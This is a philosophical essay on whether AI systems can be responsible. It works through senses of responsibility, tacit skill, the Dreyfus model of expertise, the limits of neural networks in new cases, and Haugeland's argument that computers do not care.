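# Can Machines Be Made Responsible? Tacit Human Skill, Formal Models and the Reliability of AI Systems

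## What "responsible" and "tacit" mean

Responsibility means being answerable for what one does or decides. Philosophers and engineers have argued since at least the 1970s about whether a machine could be responsible, and the question has become practical as people let computers make decisions that a responsible person used to make. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave one influential reason for doubt. In their view, people become responsible as they stop relying on rules, because a skilled person has to judge what matters in a situation and is therefore answerable for the result. It seems to follow that nobody can program a machine to be responsible if nobody can write that skill down.

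Take a driver who leaves a motorway and finds, partway round the exit ramp, that the car is going too fast and the road is wet. Physics has a rule for this. On a flat curve of radius r, the highest speed at which the tyres hold is

v = √(μgr)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is a number for the grip between tyre and road. Suppose the radius is 50 metres. With μ at 0.7 on a dry surface the limit is about 67 km/h, and if rain cuts μ to 0.4 the limit drops to about 50 km/h.

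The rule is correct, but the driver can do very little with it. No instrument on the dashboard shows μ, and the formula has no term for the lorry close behind, which makes hard braking dangerous. Braking also uses grip that the tyres need for turning, so the best response may be just to ease off the accelerator. A driver who gets round safely has picked out what mattered before any rule could apply, and probably could not explain how afterwards. If the car slides into the barrier, people will ask whether the driver was responsible, which could mean at least five things.

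### Five senses of "responsible"

Most later writers rely on distinctions that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson reprints in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. He was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job (role responsibility). He was responsible for the wreck, although he always said that the winter storms were responsible (causal responsibility). Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane (capacity responsibility). The courts held him responsible (liability responsibility), and he was morally responsible for many deaths. Later writers often add moral responsibility to Hart's four senses as a fifth, as Douer and Meyer (2023) do in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*.

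| Sense | What it asserts | On the wet curve |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | This person or thing was a cause of the outcome | The speed, the rain and a worn tyre |
| Role | These duties or tasks come with the position | Keeping control of the car |
| Liability | The law may punish this person or make them pay | Paying for the barrier |
| Capacity | This person can understand what is required and control their conduct | Being awake and of sound mind |
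| Moral | Others may fairly ask this person for reasons, and praise or blame them | Explaining the speed to an injured passenger |

Causal responsibility has the weakest requirements of the five. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Speed, rain and a worn tyre may together be enough for a slide. If removing any one of them would leave the others insufficient, each is a cause, and none has to be the main one. A person can cause harm without being to blame, as in Johnson's example of a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack and causes a crash without doing anything wrong.

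Someone can also be liable without being at fault. An employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that this vicarious responsibility requires no causal contribution. This is hard to reconcile with Porter and colleagues, who list causation as a necessary condition of liability. Their conditions for civil liability cover negligence, where someone causes harm by breaching a duty of care, but not vicarious liability.

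Moral responsibility requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and chose freely. Porter and colleagues distinguish between attributability and accountability. An act is *attributable* to someone when it was an exercise of their own agency, so that it makes sense to ask for their reasons. The person is *accountable* when they also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care, and so deserve resentment or a demand for an apology. For example, if a driver steers into a barrier to avoid a child, the act is attributable to the driver, but the driver is not accountable for the damage.

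All of this depends on capacity. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds two conditions at the core of Hart's argument and traces the idea back to Aristotle. A person must be able to grasp the considerations that bear on the action and to direct their own behaviour. The driver on the curve had to grasp such considerations, so the question of responsibility includes a question about skill. Porter and colleagues leave capacity off their list because they assume that the people in their scheme have it. That is a reasonable simplification for people, but whether a machine has capacity is one of the things in dispute.

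### Acting responsibly, taking responsibility, bearing it

In Hart's story, the remark that the captain "was not a responsible person" is about his character and fits none of the five senses. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, lists this separately as "virtue responsibility", meaning how trustworthy a person or organisation is. Porter and colleagues observe that the duties of a role can usually be defined and assigned, whereas responsibility as a virtue is open-ended and people take it on voluntarily.

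The philosopher Arthur Kuflik drew up a list with computers in mind. His essay *Computers in Control* (1999), which Weckert (2007) reprinted in *Computer Ethics*, distinguishes six senses:

- *Causal*: hurricane winds are responsible for felling an oak.
- *Functional role*: the heart is responsible for pumping blood.
- *Moral accountability*: a person gives reasons for their conduct, weighs reasons they had overlooked, admits when their own were not good enough, asks forgiveness and looks for ways to make amends.
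- *Honorific*: a person takes care over how their behaviour affects others. The opposite is "irresponsible".
- *Role*: a person has a justified task and is also morally accountable for it.
- *Oversight*: a person reviews how someone or something else performs, and can back it up, override it or suspend it.

Kuflik illustrates oversight with power steering. When it fails, the driver can still turn the wheel by hand, with more effort. He held that responsible people can never entirely give up responsibility for oversight. He left open whether a machine might some day be morally accountable, saying only that the answer should depend on how it functions, not what it is made of.

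These lists raise three questions about machines. *Responsible conduct* means acting as a conscientious person in the same role would, including where the instructions don't cover the situation. This is close to the honorific sense, except that for Kuflik only something others could hold to account can be responsible or irresponsible in that sense. Dropping that condition makes it possible to examine a machine's behaviour without first settling whether the machine can be held to account. *Taking responsibility* means treating an outcome as one's own by caring how it turns out, admitting errors and correcting them. *Bearing responsibility* means being a fitting target of blame, praise or a demand for reasons.

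Something can have one of these without having the others. A thermostat controls a room's temperature as a conscientious caretaker would, so long as nothing unusual happens. If someone leaves a window open in January, it runs the boiler all night, which the caretaker would not do. The thermostat therefore matches responsible conduct over a narrow range, and even within that range it neither owns the result nor can sensibly be blamed for it.

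Suppose a newly qualified nurse gives a wrong dose, reports it at once, stays with the patient and changes how she works. She has taken responsibility about as fully as anyone can. Her conduct still fell short, and much of the blame may lie with the managers who left her alone with an unfamiliar pump.

A company can bear legal responsibility without being at fault. Johnson describes a firm that is strictly liable for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. She adds that such a firm has no causal connection with the harm, which seems too strong, since the firm made the product. It is less clear whether a company can also take responsibility. Porter and colleagues treat an institution's moral agency as reducible to that of its members, and on that view any regret belongs to the people who work there.

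### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can tell

The other half of the Dreyfus argument concerns skill. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is so. He rejected the view, now called intellectualism, that all skill is really knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his main objection, which is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always required consulting a proposition first. People can do this well or badly, since a driver on a wet curve may recall a maxim that suits a dry one. To consult intelligently, the driver would first have to consult another proposition about which maxim to use, then another about that, and so on, and could never begin to act.

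Intellectualists reply that consulting knowledge need not be a deliberate act. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deliberately thinking about it, so the regress stops after one step. Ryle's defenders answer that choosing the right maxim from all those one knows can be done intelligently or stupidly even when it is not deliberate, which starts the regress again. Philosophers have not settled this dispute. The version of the regress that applies to the wet curve is the one about choosing the right maxim, because the difficulty there lay in seeing which considerations counted.

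Ryle also argued that facts are not enough. Someone may watch a swimmer, hear from an instructor "that is a way in which you could swim too", believe it, and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually answer that the swimmer knows the same fact in a practical way that the onlooker lacks. Critics find this "practical way" obscure. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that the system running it can already perform. So people who agree that skill is not a body of facts can still disagree about whether it has the structure of a program.

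Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" (Polanyi, 1962). He could say that he knew how to ride a bicycle and swim, for example, but not how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*, according to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*.

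Ryle makes a logical claim that applying a rule well takes something other than another rule. Polanyi's claim is about what people can report. Both allow that a description of the skill may exist. A cyclist cannot state how she balances, yet an engineer may write down equations for a bicycle and rider that she has never seen. *Tacit skill* here therefore means an ability that a person exercises well without being able to state fully how. The term concerns only what people can state about their own ability, so an outside investigator might still be able to work out more.

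### Explicit and learned models

An *explicit model* is a description in stated variables and rules that another person or a computer can apply step by step. The formula for the curve is one example, and a thermostat embodies another, with a single variable and a single threshold. Kuflik had systems like these in mind when he wrote that computers carry out decisions people have already made about which factors to consider and which strategies to follow.

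A *learned model* is made differently. In a neural network, the most common kind, the behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers that start out more or less arbitrary. Engineers might feed in video of thousands of exit ramps, each paired with the speed that a good driver chose. For each clip, the network computes a speed, and a training procedure measures how far it is from the driver's speed, then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the computed speeds come close to the drivers' speeds. People chose the examples, the target and the general layout of the network, but nobody wrote a rule saying that a sheen on the tarmac means less grip. Porter and colleagues call such systems under-specified because they reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which leaves engineers less certain what the systems will do.

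The network is in a sense a list of rules, because a computer runs it as a long series of multiplications and additions, which a clerk could work through on paper. But the arithmetic need not have any line for wetness or for the lorry behind, and the clerk could finish without learning why the car ought to slow down. An explicit model differs because its variables mean something to the person applying it.

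A network resembles tacit human skill in that it can perform well when nobody can fully state how, but it may differ in many other ways. A person who learned to drive in a dry country will often notice that snow is new to them, and slow down or ask for help. We would have to test a network trained on dry roads to find out whether it does anything comparable.

### Reliability and responsibility

*Reliability* means performing correctly and consistently, even when conditions change slightly, and failing only in foreseeable and limited ways. A reliable lift opens its doors at the right floor for years, and when something breaks, the brakes hold the car in place. This doesn't make the lift conscientious or responsible, and after an accident investigators talk to the maintenance firm.

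A responsible surgeon can still lose a patient. Suppose she judges the risks honestly and operates with care, but the patient dies of a complication that kills a known fraction of patients. She then explains to the family what happened and reviews the case with colleagues. Her failure rate for that operation might be several orders of magnitude higher than the lift's, and it would not count against her character.

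Reliability and responsibility are still connected. Porter and colleagues include reliability among the traits of a responsible person, alongside care for others and practical wisdom. Knowing how reliable you are is also part of acting well, since a surgeon who knows she cannot do a procedure dependably should refer the patient to someone who can. And people who answer for a system have a motive to improve it. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, quotes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who recommended accountability as a tool for getting more reliable systems. The same entry complained that everyone expected computers to match the reliability of the people they replaced, while hardly anyone had tried to match those people's responsibility.

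Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. A formal model of responsibility can show that one sense of the word can be defined exactly and whether the definition gives sensible verdicts, but not that a machine satisfying it cares about anything. Studies of human experts test the premise about skill, including whether experts who have moved through the Dreyfus stages do better than people who follow written rules. Experiments on AI systems provide evidence about responsible conduct and about outward signs of taking responsibility, such as admitting a mistake. Repeated measurements of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, show how dependable that conduct is. Records of deployed machines include real stakes and people who had to put things right, both of which laboratory studies leave out. Surveys and court rulings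 show whom people hold responsible, which is good evidence about a social practice but weaker evidence about who deserves the blame.

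## The argument from skill

The Dreyfus argument rests on an account of how adults learn a skill, which began with a research grant from the US Air Force. Pilots prepared for emergencies by memorising written rules and took a test on them every few months. Jack Thorpe, a psychologist in the service, thought practice in simulated emergencies would teach them more, and he wanted an academic ally. Hubert Dreyfus told Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, that he and his brother Stuart knew nothing about pilots. They thought about cars and drivers instead, then changed these to planes and pilots before submitting the work. Stuart, a good chess player, asked himself what he had done when learning to drive and to play chess.

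### Five stages, from rules to intuition

*The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) summarises the mature version of the model. An earlier version appeared in the Dreyfus brothers' book *Mind Over Machine* (1986).

A *novice* follows rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience. A learner driver shifts into second gear when the speedometer points to 10. A chess beginner memorises a value for each type of piece, then exchanges pieces whenever the ones captured are worth more than the ones lost. Both rules soon fail, because the car stalls on a hill or under a heavy load, and a cunning opponent gives up a valuable piece to gain a better position.

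An *advanced beginner* has met enough real cases to notice things that nobody has defined. The driver shifts up when the engine sounds like it is racing and down when it sounds like it is straining. The chess player learns to spot a weakened king's side. Following Polanyi, Dreyfus calls such instructions "maxims" because they are useful only to someone who already understands the domain a little.

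By the third stage the learner can recognise so many features that attending to them all is exhausting. A *competent* performer copes by adopting a plan, or "perspective", that determines which features to attend to and which to ignore. A competent driver leaving the motorway thinks about speed, not gears. He considers the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, then decides whether to ease off the accelerator, lift his foot altogether or brake. A chess player who decides to attack the enemy king ignores the weaknesses that the attack creates in his own position. He will lose pieces in the attack, so making it too early or too late will almost surely lose him the game.

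A *proficient* performer no longer has to choose a perspective. The driver feels through the seat that the car is going too fast for a wet curve, but still has to work out whether to brake. A chess master sees almost immediately that an attack is needed, then calculates how to carry it out.

The *expert* also sees what to do. On the exit ramp, the driver lifts off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without comparing alternatives. Excellent chess players play almost as well with only five to ten seconds a move, and one master whom the brothers tested held his own while adding up numbers. Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position. He thinks experience gradually splits each broad class of similar situations into smaller classes, until each has its own response.

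| Stage | Recognises | How the performer knows what matters | How the performer decides | Emotional involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Context-free features | Has no perspective yet | Analysis | None |
| Advanced beginner | Also aspects learned from examples | Has no perspective yet | Analysis | None |
| Competent | Both | Chooses a perspective | Analysis | In the outcome |
| Proficient | Both | Sees it at once | Analysis | In understanding the situation, but not in deciding |
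| Expert | Both | Sees it at once | Intuition | Throughout |

### Responsibility at the third stage

Responsibility begins when the learner has to choose a perspective. A competent driver wants a rule for deciding whether to think about speed or gears, but according to Dreyfus, no instructor can supply one because situations differ in more ways than anyone can name. The driver has to decide without being sure of being right. A novice whose car stalls can blame the rule, but the competent learner has no such excuse and "feels responsible for his or her choice".

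In the model, this feeling also makes further learning possible. A driver who gets round the curve is relieved, and one who starts to skid is shaken. These experiences strengthen the perspectives that worked and weaken the ones that didn't, until the right perspective comes to mind unprompted. Dreyfus adds that learners have to replay their successes and failures step by step, absorbing them without analysing them. People who retreat to the safety of rules stay at the competence stage, as Patricia Benner reported of nurses who avoided involvement.

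The original model contained none of this. In their report for the Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) named the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. In that version, the competent pilot recognises conditions such as "verging on stall" and corrects them by following guidelines that treat every condition as equally important. Perspectives appear only at the next stage, proficiency, and a footnote defers cases where the right perspective is in doubt to a companion paper. Neither the report's main text nor *Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984), a magazine article that retells the story of the driver, mentions responsibility.

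The 1980 work collected and organised what skilled people, including a jazz pianist, chess players and pilots, reported about learning. These reports are good evidence of how learning feels, but weaker evidence that feeling responsible produces expertise, since extensive practice may both improve people's skill and make them feel more involved in it.

### The argument in steps

Neither brother set out the whole argument in one place, but a reader can assemble it from their writings:

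1. The rules of a skill do not settle which features of a situation are relevant.
2. Further rules for applying those rules would need applying in their turn, and so on without end.
3. A learner who is to get past the beginner's stages must therefore choose what to treat as important.
4. The learner feels that choice as their own, and so feels responsible for the result.
5. This involvement is what turns experience into expertise.
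6. A computer follows rules and is not involved.
7. A computer therefore gains neither expertise nor responsibility.

The conclusion about responsibility does not follow without a further premise that whatever lacks a feeling of responsibility is not responsible. The steps about the learner explain only where that feeling comes from. The conclusion about expertise is better supported, provided that involvement is the only way to gain expertise.

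### Whether rules run out

Stuart Dreyfus himself argues that rules cannot cover every situation because there are more situations than anyone can name, so nobody can give the learner instructions for each. Thirty yes-or-no features already make 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. But a rule can cover cases without listing them. The formula for the wet curve covers infinitely many combinations of grip and radius. The formula's weakness was that it left out the lorry close behind, and that nobody could say in advance what else might matter on another day. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that the relevant considerations are open-ended, not just numerous.

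A different argument is that rules for applying rules lead to a regress. A driver who follows the rule "slow down before a wet curve" might be given a second rule, "brake gently if a lorry is close behind". The driver now has to judge what counts as close, and whether the lorry matters more than the water. A third rule might rank the two dangers by the lorry's distance, but the driver would still have to apply it to a lorry that is very near and already braking. Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that any rule for applying rules would itself require judgement, so judgement has to be a talent that people exercise and cannot simply be taught. Ryle's objection to intellectualism has the same form. Hubert Dreyfus applied the argument to computers in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which includes a chapter called "Orderly Behavior Without Recourse to Rules".

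The regress does show that anything that acts must at some point do so without consulting a further rule. This is as true of a computer as of a person, since a circuit carries out an instruction without looking up a rule for how to do so, much as a driver at some point simply brakes. But acting without a further rule doesn't ensure that the action is right, because a badly designed program does the same and can still drive the car into the barrier.

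In the 1980s there was fairly good evidence that rule-based programs fell short of human experts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus cited a test of Internist-I, a program for medical diagnosis, on the records of nineteen patients with 43 confirmed conditions. The program missed 18 of the conditions, a team of hospital clinicians missed 15 and a committee of medical experts missed 8. The difference between the program and the hospital clinicians is too small to mean much in a sample of this size, but the experts did much better than both. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that no program using rules extracted from experts would ever surpass those experts.

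The computer scientist John McCarthy (1986), a founder of artificial intelligence, agreed in *Reply to Dreyfus's* that nobody had yet got common sense into a computer, but denied that this proved the problem insoluble. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, and it took them until the late 1970s to work out a formal treatment of non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. McCarthy also distrusted the appeal to experience. People can observe very little of what their own brains do, so an expert who notices no intermediate steps may still be taking them.

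McCarthy was right about the logic, but his preferred method, writing common sense down in logical form, has not produced general common sense either. Machines did improve, mostly through a method that neither side had relied on in the early debates.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Suppose two competent drivers take the exit ramp too fast and hit the same barrier. One is shaken for weeks and the other shrugs. A court would treat them alike, and an injured passenger would probably blame the one who shrugged more. Someone can also feel responsible without being to blame, like a careful driver who could not have avoided hitting a child who ran into the road. The feeling Dreyfus describes is part of *taking* responsibility. Whether a person *bears* responsibility depends on what they did, what they could have known, and standards that other people can apply.

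The novice's excuse also doesn't always work. Someone who drives onto a motorway after a single lesson and then blames the instructor's rules overlooks their own decision to drive there. Dreyfus wrote only that novices can "rationalize" their mistakes this way, which may accurately describe how beginners think even if the excuse is a poor defence.

Experts are also a problem for the model. If responsibility comes from having to choose a perspective when no rule dictates one, then experts, who no longer choose, should have less of it than competent performers do. Stuart Dreyfus wrote that an expert normally "does not even think". *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) restates the model with a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated people, who deliberately experiment with new responses. This restores some choice for masters but not for ordinary experts.

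Shields and colleagues raised a version of this problem with Hubert Dreyfus, asking where agency lies when an expert acts. He answered that it lies in the experience of "letting it happen". A tennis player lets her arm go to the right place, sensing that she could stop it. A stream running downhill also responds to its surroundings in the most efficient way, he said, but it has no sense that it could stop. When he drives, his foot works the clutch without his noticing, but if the clutch sticks, he takes over at once.

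This is a better basis for holding experts responsible, and it resembles the power to override that Kuflik called oversight. But it has little to do with tacit skill, since a pilot working through a printed checklist can also stop, and is answerable for not stopping when the checklist plainly doesn't fit. Engineers can also build a machine that monitors and halts itself, so the contrast with the stream depends on whether the machine has any *sense* of letting something happen.

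### Game programs and the need for involvement

Stuart Dreyfus wrote that proficiency seems to develop "if, and only if" the learner takes in experience in an embodied way, without theory. At the time of *Mindless Machines*, game programs seemed to support the brothers' view. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet by three and a half games to one and a half. In 1984 he beat the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, by four games to none.

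Thirteen years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined some 200 million positions a second, which no human can do, so its win refuted a prediction about machines but showed little about how people become experts. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a more direct challenge. It started with the rules of chess and an untrained neural network, and it learned by playing against itself. After each game a training procedure adjusted the network to better predict the result and to favour the moves a search had found strongest. It soon played better than any human.

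In Dreyfus's account, elation and remorse strengthen the perspectives that succeed and inhibit those that fail. In AlphaZero, a number representing a win, draw or loss serves a similar purpose. People may well learn from results through these emotions, but a learner can evidently use results without having emotions.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) had already partly conceded this in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. They saw no obvious theoretical reason why neural networks should fail at chess, because human biological needs and desires play little or no part in chess. If so, involvement is at most a condition of human expertise, or of expertise in areas where those needs and desires matter.

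Whether a machine can be responsible is a separate question from how skilled it is. Stuart Dreyfus recalled the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines don't care about winning, and AlphaZero's strength is no reason to disagree.

### Neural networks

"A computer follows rules" and "a computer is not involved" are separate premises, and only the first fails for learned models. The Dreyfus brothers relied heavily on the first premise in the mid-1980s. *Communication breakdown* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986), an extract from an article for *Technology Review*, quotes Patrick Suppes, a pioneer of computer-aided teaching, who wrote in 1966 that a computer would need "an explicit theory of talking" before it could talk appropriately. The brothers replied that no such theory existed and, if their analysis of human intelligence was correct, none ever would.

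They seem to have been right about the theory. But language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, now hold conversations without one. The brothers and Suppes wrongly assumed that talking machines required an explicit theory.

By 1992 Dreyfus and Dreyfus had given up that assumption. They wrote that their model of skill had "cried out for connectionist implementation", meaning a neural network, because a network learns from cases and needs no theory of the domain. They now worried about new cases, because examples don't settle what is relevant any more than rules do.

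The exit ramp shows why. Suppose that in every training clip of a wet road the other cars have their headlights on, and in every clip of a dry road they have them off. Let *w* be 1 if the road is wet and 0 if it is dry, and let *h* be 1 if the headlights are on and 0 if they are off. Imagine a very simple network that computes the speed in km/h as

speed = 67 − *a*·*w* − *b*·*h*

where training sets *a* and *b*. The good drivers took dry ramps at 67 and wet ones at 50, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 17 will match every clip perfectly. One network might end up with *a* = 17 and *b* = 0, and another with *a* = 0 and *b* = 17. No test on similar clips could tell them apart. Then comes a shower at noon, when the road is wet and nobody has switched their lights on. The first network computes 50 km/h and the second 67, and the second car slides off.

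The problem is worse in real networks, which have vastly more numbers to set. The brothers pointed out that even tens of thousands of correct examples would not determine them all, so two networks could agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones. They suspected that the success stories of the day came from training many networks and publicising the one that happened to do best on some extra test cases. They also retold what they called a legend, best taken as an illustration, about an army project to recognise tanks hidden among trees. The network did well even on photographs held back from its training, but failed completely on a fresh set from the same woods. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

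People with different experiences tend to agree about new cases. In 1992 the brothers attributed this to early training, in which future experts learn the same rules and concepts. This leaves their brains in similar states, which later experience modifies without making them very different. On this view, a network would also have to progress from rules to intuition, but nobody knew how to build one that did.

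Three years later Hubert gave a different explanation. He told Shields and colleagues that some people become experts without learning rules. He had heard, for example, of Indonesian dancers whose teachers simply move their limbs into position. He now argued that what people share is a human body. Any two things are alike in indefinitely many ways (he and his coffee cup were both material objects in Lexington, Kentucky), and human bodies, brains and desires determine which similarities seem important to people. He said that a network without a body like ours "couldn't learn to get around in our world", and that when one did learn the right thing, it was by luck.

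This argument was too pessimistic about what networks could learn from human data. Very large collections of text contain a lot of information about which similarities matter to people, and Hubert himself guessed that a system might not need much of a body to understand our concepts. The worry about new cases has held up better. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) defend the Dreyfus model while accepting that AI now lets novices produce expert-level work. They describe current systems as "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. A system that picked out different similarities than we do would behave this way, but gaps in its training data could have the same effect.

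### Ethics as a skill

The brothers extended the model from driving and chess to moral life. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had described six stages of moral development. In the highest, a person acts on universal principles. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas built on Kohlberg's work, but Carol Gilligan objected that the women she interviewed showed maturity by being open to the details of a situation. Hubert Dreyfus sided with Gilligan. He told Shields and colleagues that Kohlberg's final stage looked just like the first stage of learning a skill, when a beginner can justify every move by stating a rule.

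Hubert's example was Kant's case of a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether your friend is inside. Kant held that even then you must not lie. Hubert compared this to exchanging chess pieces whenever the numbers are favourable. If you told the truth and your friend was killed, you might adopt a maxim, such as telling the truth only when nobody will get hurt. With more experience you would evade, lie or tell the truth as the situation required, and other people could trust you to do so, as in Aristotle's picture of practical wisdom.

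The comparison with beginners is weaker than it looks, because a principle that someone reaches after years of reflection may be worded like a beginner's rule but used differently. An engineer and a learner driver can both state the formula for the curve, but only the engineer knows when to distrust it. Kohlberg's mature reasoner may also be using principles to justify a decision they reached in some other way, in which case they and the Dreyfus expert could be the same person.

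Feeling matters more in ethics than in chess. A chess player who felt nothing would still know who had won. In ethics, Hubert said, there are no external tests of success, and a person learns by feeling regret or satisfaction afterwards. Someone without the appropriate regrets would be like a driver who enjoyed skidding round curves, and would never become good by the standards of their culture. AlphaZero does not answer this argument, because its designers could take their measure of success from the rules of chess. A machine that learned ethics would need another measure, most obviously people's verdicts on what it did. Children partly learn from such verdicts too, though they usually come to feel the regret themselves.

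When the interviewers asked whether we should blame people who remain ethical novices, Hubert replied that nobody had ever asked him that. He said that one could only hope for most people to be competent, and that "we don't even blame" psychopaths, who feel no remorse and so never learn. This links feeling to blame, which the argument in steps did not do, but the answer was unprepared and he did not defend it.

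The related claim that moral judgement cannot be codified does not depend on the five stages. The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), arguing that if moral judgement cannot be codified, programmers cannot give it to a weapon by writing rules. For anyone who doubted this argument, they added that even a machine that always made the right choice would not make it for the right reasons.

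Codifying moral judgement can mean stating it as principles that a person could understand and apply, or capturing it in any computation, however long and unreadable. McDowell's argument concerns the first, and it is plausible that no list of such principles gets every case right. It would take much more to show that no computation, such as a neural network, could match the verdicts of a good judge. Uncodifiability is therefore a strong objection to programming a machine with a list of moral principles, but only a weak one to training it on examples. Trainers still face a practical difficulty, because without a code they can check new verdicts only against the opinions of people whose judgement they trust.

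### What principles are for

Hubert Dreyfus saw that his view made experts hard to question. He imagined a ballistics expert who tells a jury that a bullet came from a particular gun but cannot explain how he knows. A second expert disagrees, using charts and pointing to lines on the bullet. Hubert thought the jury should believe the first expert if he had been right about all of the last 20 bullets.

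A score of twenty out of twenty is weaker evidence than it seems, because an expert who was wrong 14 per cent of the time would still get 20 in a row right about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The larger problem is that the jury has a record to judge by only because somebody could find out independently which gun had fired each bullet, and ethics has no such record. Hubert accepted this, and said that only other experts can recognise an ethical expert and that there is no appeal to anyone outside their circle.

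Hubert then considered a doctor who advises switching off a patient's life support and can say only that long experience has taught him when to do it. He admitted that this "makes you feel rather creepy", but he would rather have a wise old doctor decide than a computer or a person with a checklist. His interviewers pointed out that nobody can ask the dead patient for an opinion, and that medical training may lead doctors to undervalue the lives of disabled people. Hubert suggested asking the family how they felt five years later.

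By then it is rather late to challenge the decision. If the doctor says at the time that he gave weight to the cost of treatment, the family can reply that cost should not count, or ask whether he would have said the same of a richer patient. If he gives no grounds, they can only trust him or not. Principles are useful for checking a decision even when they played no part in reaching it, just as multiplication is a good way to check a division done in one's head. This matters for responsibility in particular, because being accountable in Kuflik's sense means giving one's reasons and weighing reasons one had overlooked.

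Hubert had a fair reply. Leukaemia doctors told him that government agencies made them state rules for their decisions, then complained that the rules did not lead to the treatment the doctors recommended. The doctors had made up the rules afterwards because they were required to. That is a good reason not to treat such rules as an account of how doctors think. But a mismatch between the stated rule and the recommendation is still worth knowing about, because either the rule is incomplete or the recommendation is wrong.

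Explicit statements also let people pool what they know. McCarthy's example was Sherlock Holmes, who combined the facts that a dog did not bark and that the horse trainer was its master, and inferred that the trainer had stolen the horse. McCarthy complained that the Dreyfus model treats each skill as learned separately and makes no use of the fact that people communicate mainly in declarative sentences. A nurse and a relative may each know something that a hospital doctor does not, and the doctor can use it in his intuitive judgment only if they tell him.

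A person can give reasons without having a set of rules. A doctor, for example, may be unable to write a rule for all patients but still be able to explain why this patient differs from the last one. McDowell denied that morality could be codified, but Rousse and Scapini list him among the philosophers who criticize the Dreyfus model for allowing too little conceptual thought in expert action.

Rousse and Scapini have moved some way in this direction. In their account, good judgement includes grasping *why* things are going well or badly, and teachers and coaches can usually put some of this into words, though never all of it. They treat responsibility as a kind of promise. An engineer who delivers software promises to answer for it, to repair it if it fails and to make amends if the failure was her fault.

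Rousse and Scapini call it "ultimately an empirical question" whether AI systems will ever show such competence in their dealings with people. They still hold that people cannot hand this responsibility over completely, because then nobody would be left to argue with, which was Hannah Arendt's complaint about bureaucracy. The brothers had argued that computers could not acquire the skill. Rousse and Scapini argue mainly from what people would lose by delegating, and their case would stand even if a machine had the skill.

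## The argument from caring, and other conditions for bearing responsibility

John Haugeland, a student of Hubert Dreyfus, remarked that chess machines don't care about winning, and he thought this indifference kept computers from understanding anything. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) quotes his best-known line, "Computers don't give a damn." He argued that understanding something takes a commitment to getting it right, that nobody can have this commitment unless something is at stake for them, and that nothing is at stake for a computer. If he was right, a machine could match an expert at every skill and still be unable to take responsibility for anything.

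### Getting things right

Haugeland began with language. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, he thought that some remarks make sense only to someone who can feel guilt, shame or embarrassment, and that a computer has no sense of self for an experience to diminish. Suppose a man tells his friends that he waved back at a stranger who was waving at someone behind him. A translator who had never felt embarrassed might translate every word correctly without understanding why he told the story.

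Haugeland's claim has held up poorly as a prediction about performance. A language model can explain why the story is embarrassing and write a sympathetic reply. The claim now has to be that understanding involves more than responding appropriately, and he explains in his later work what else it involves.

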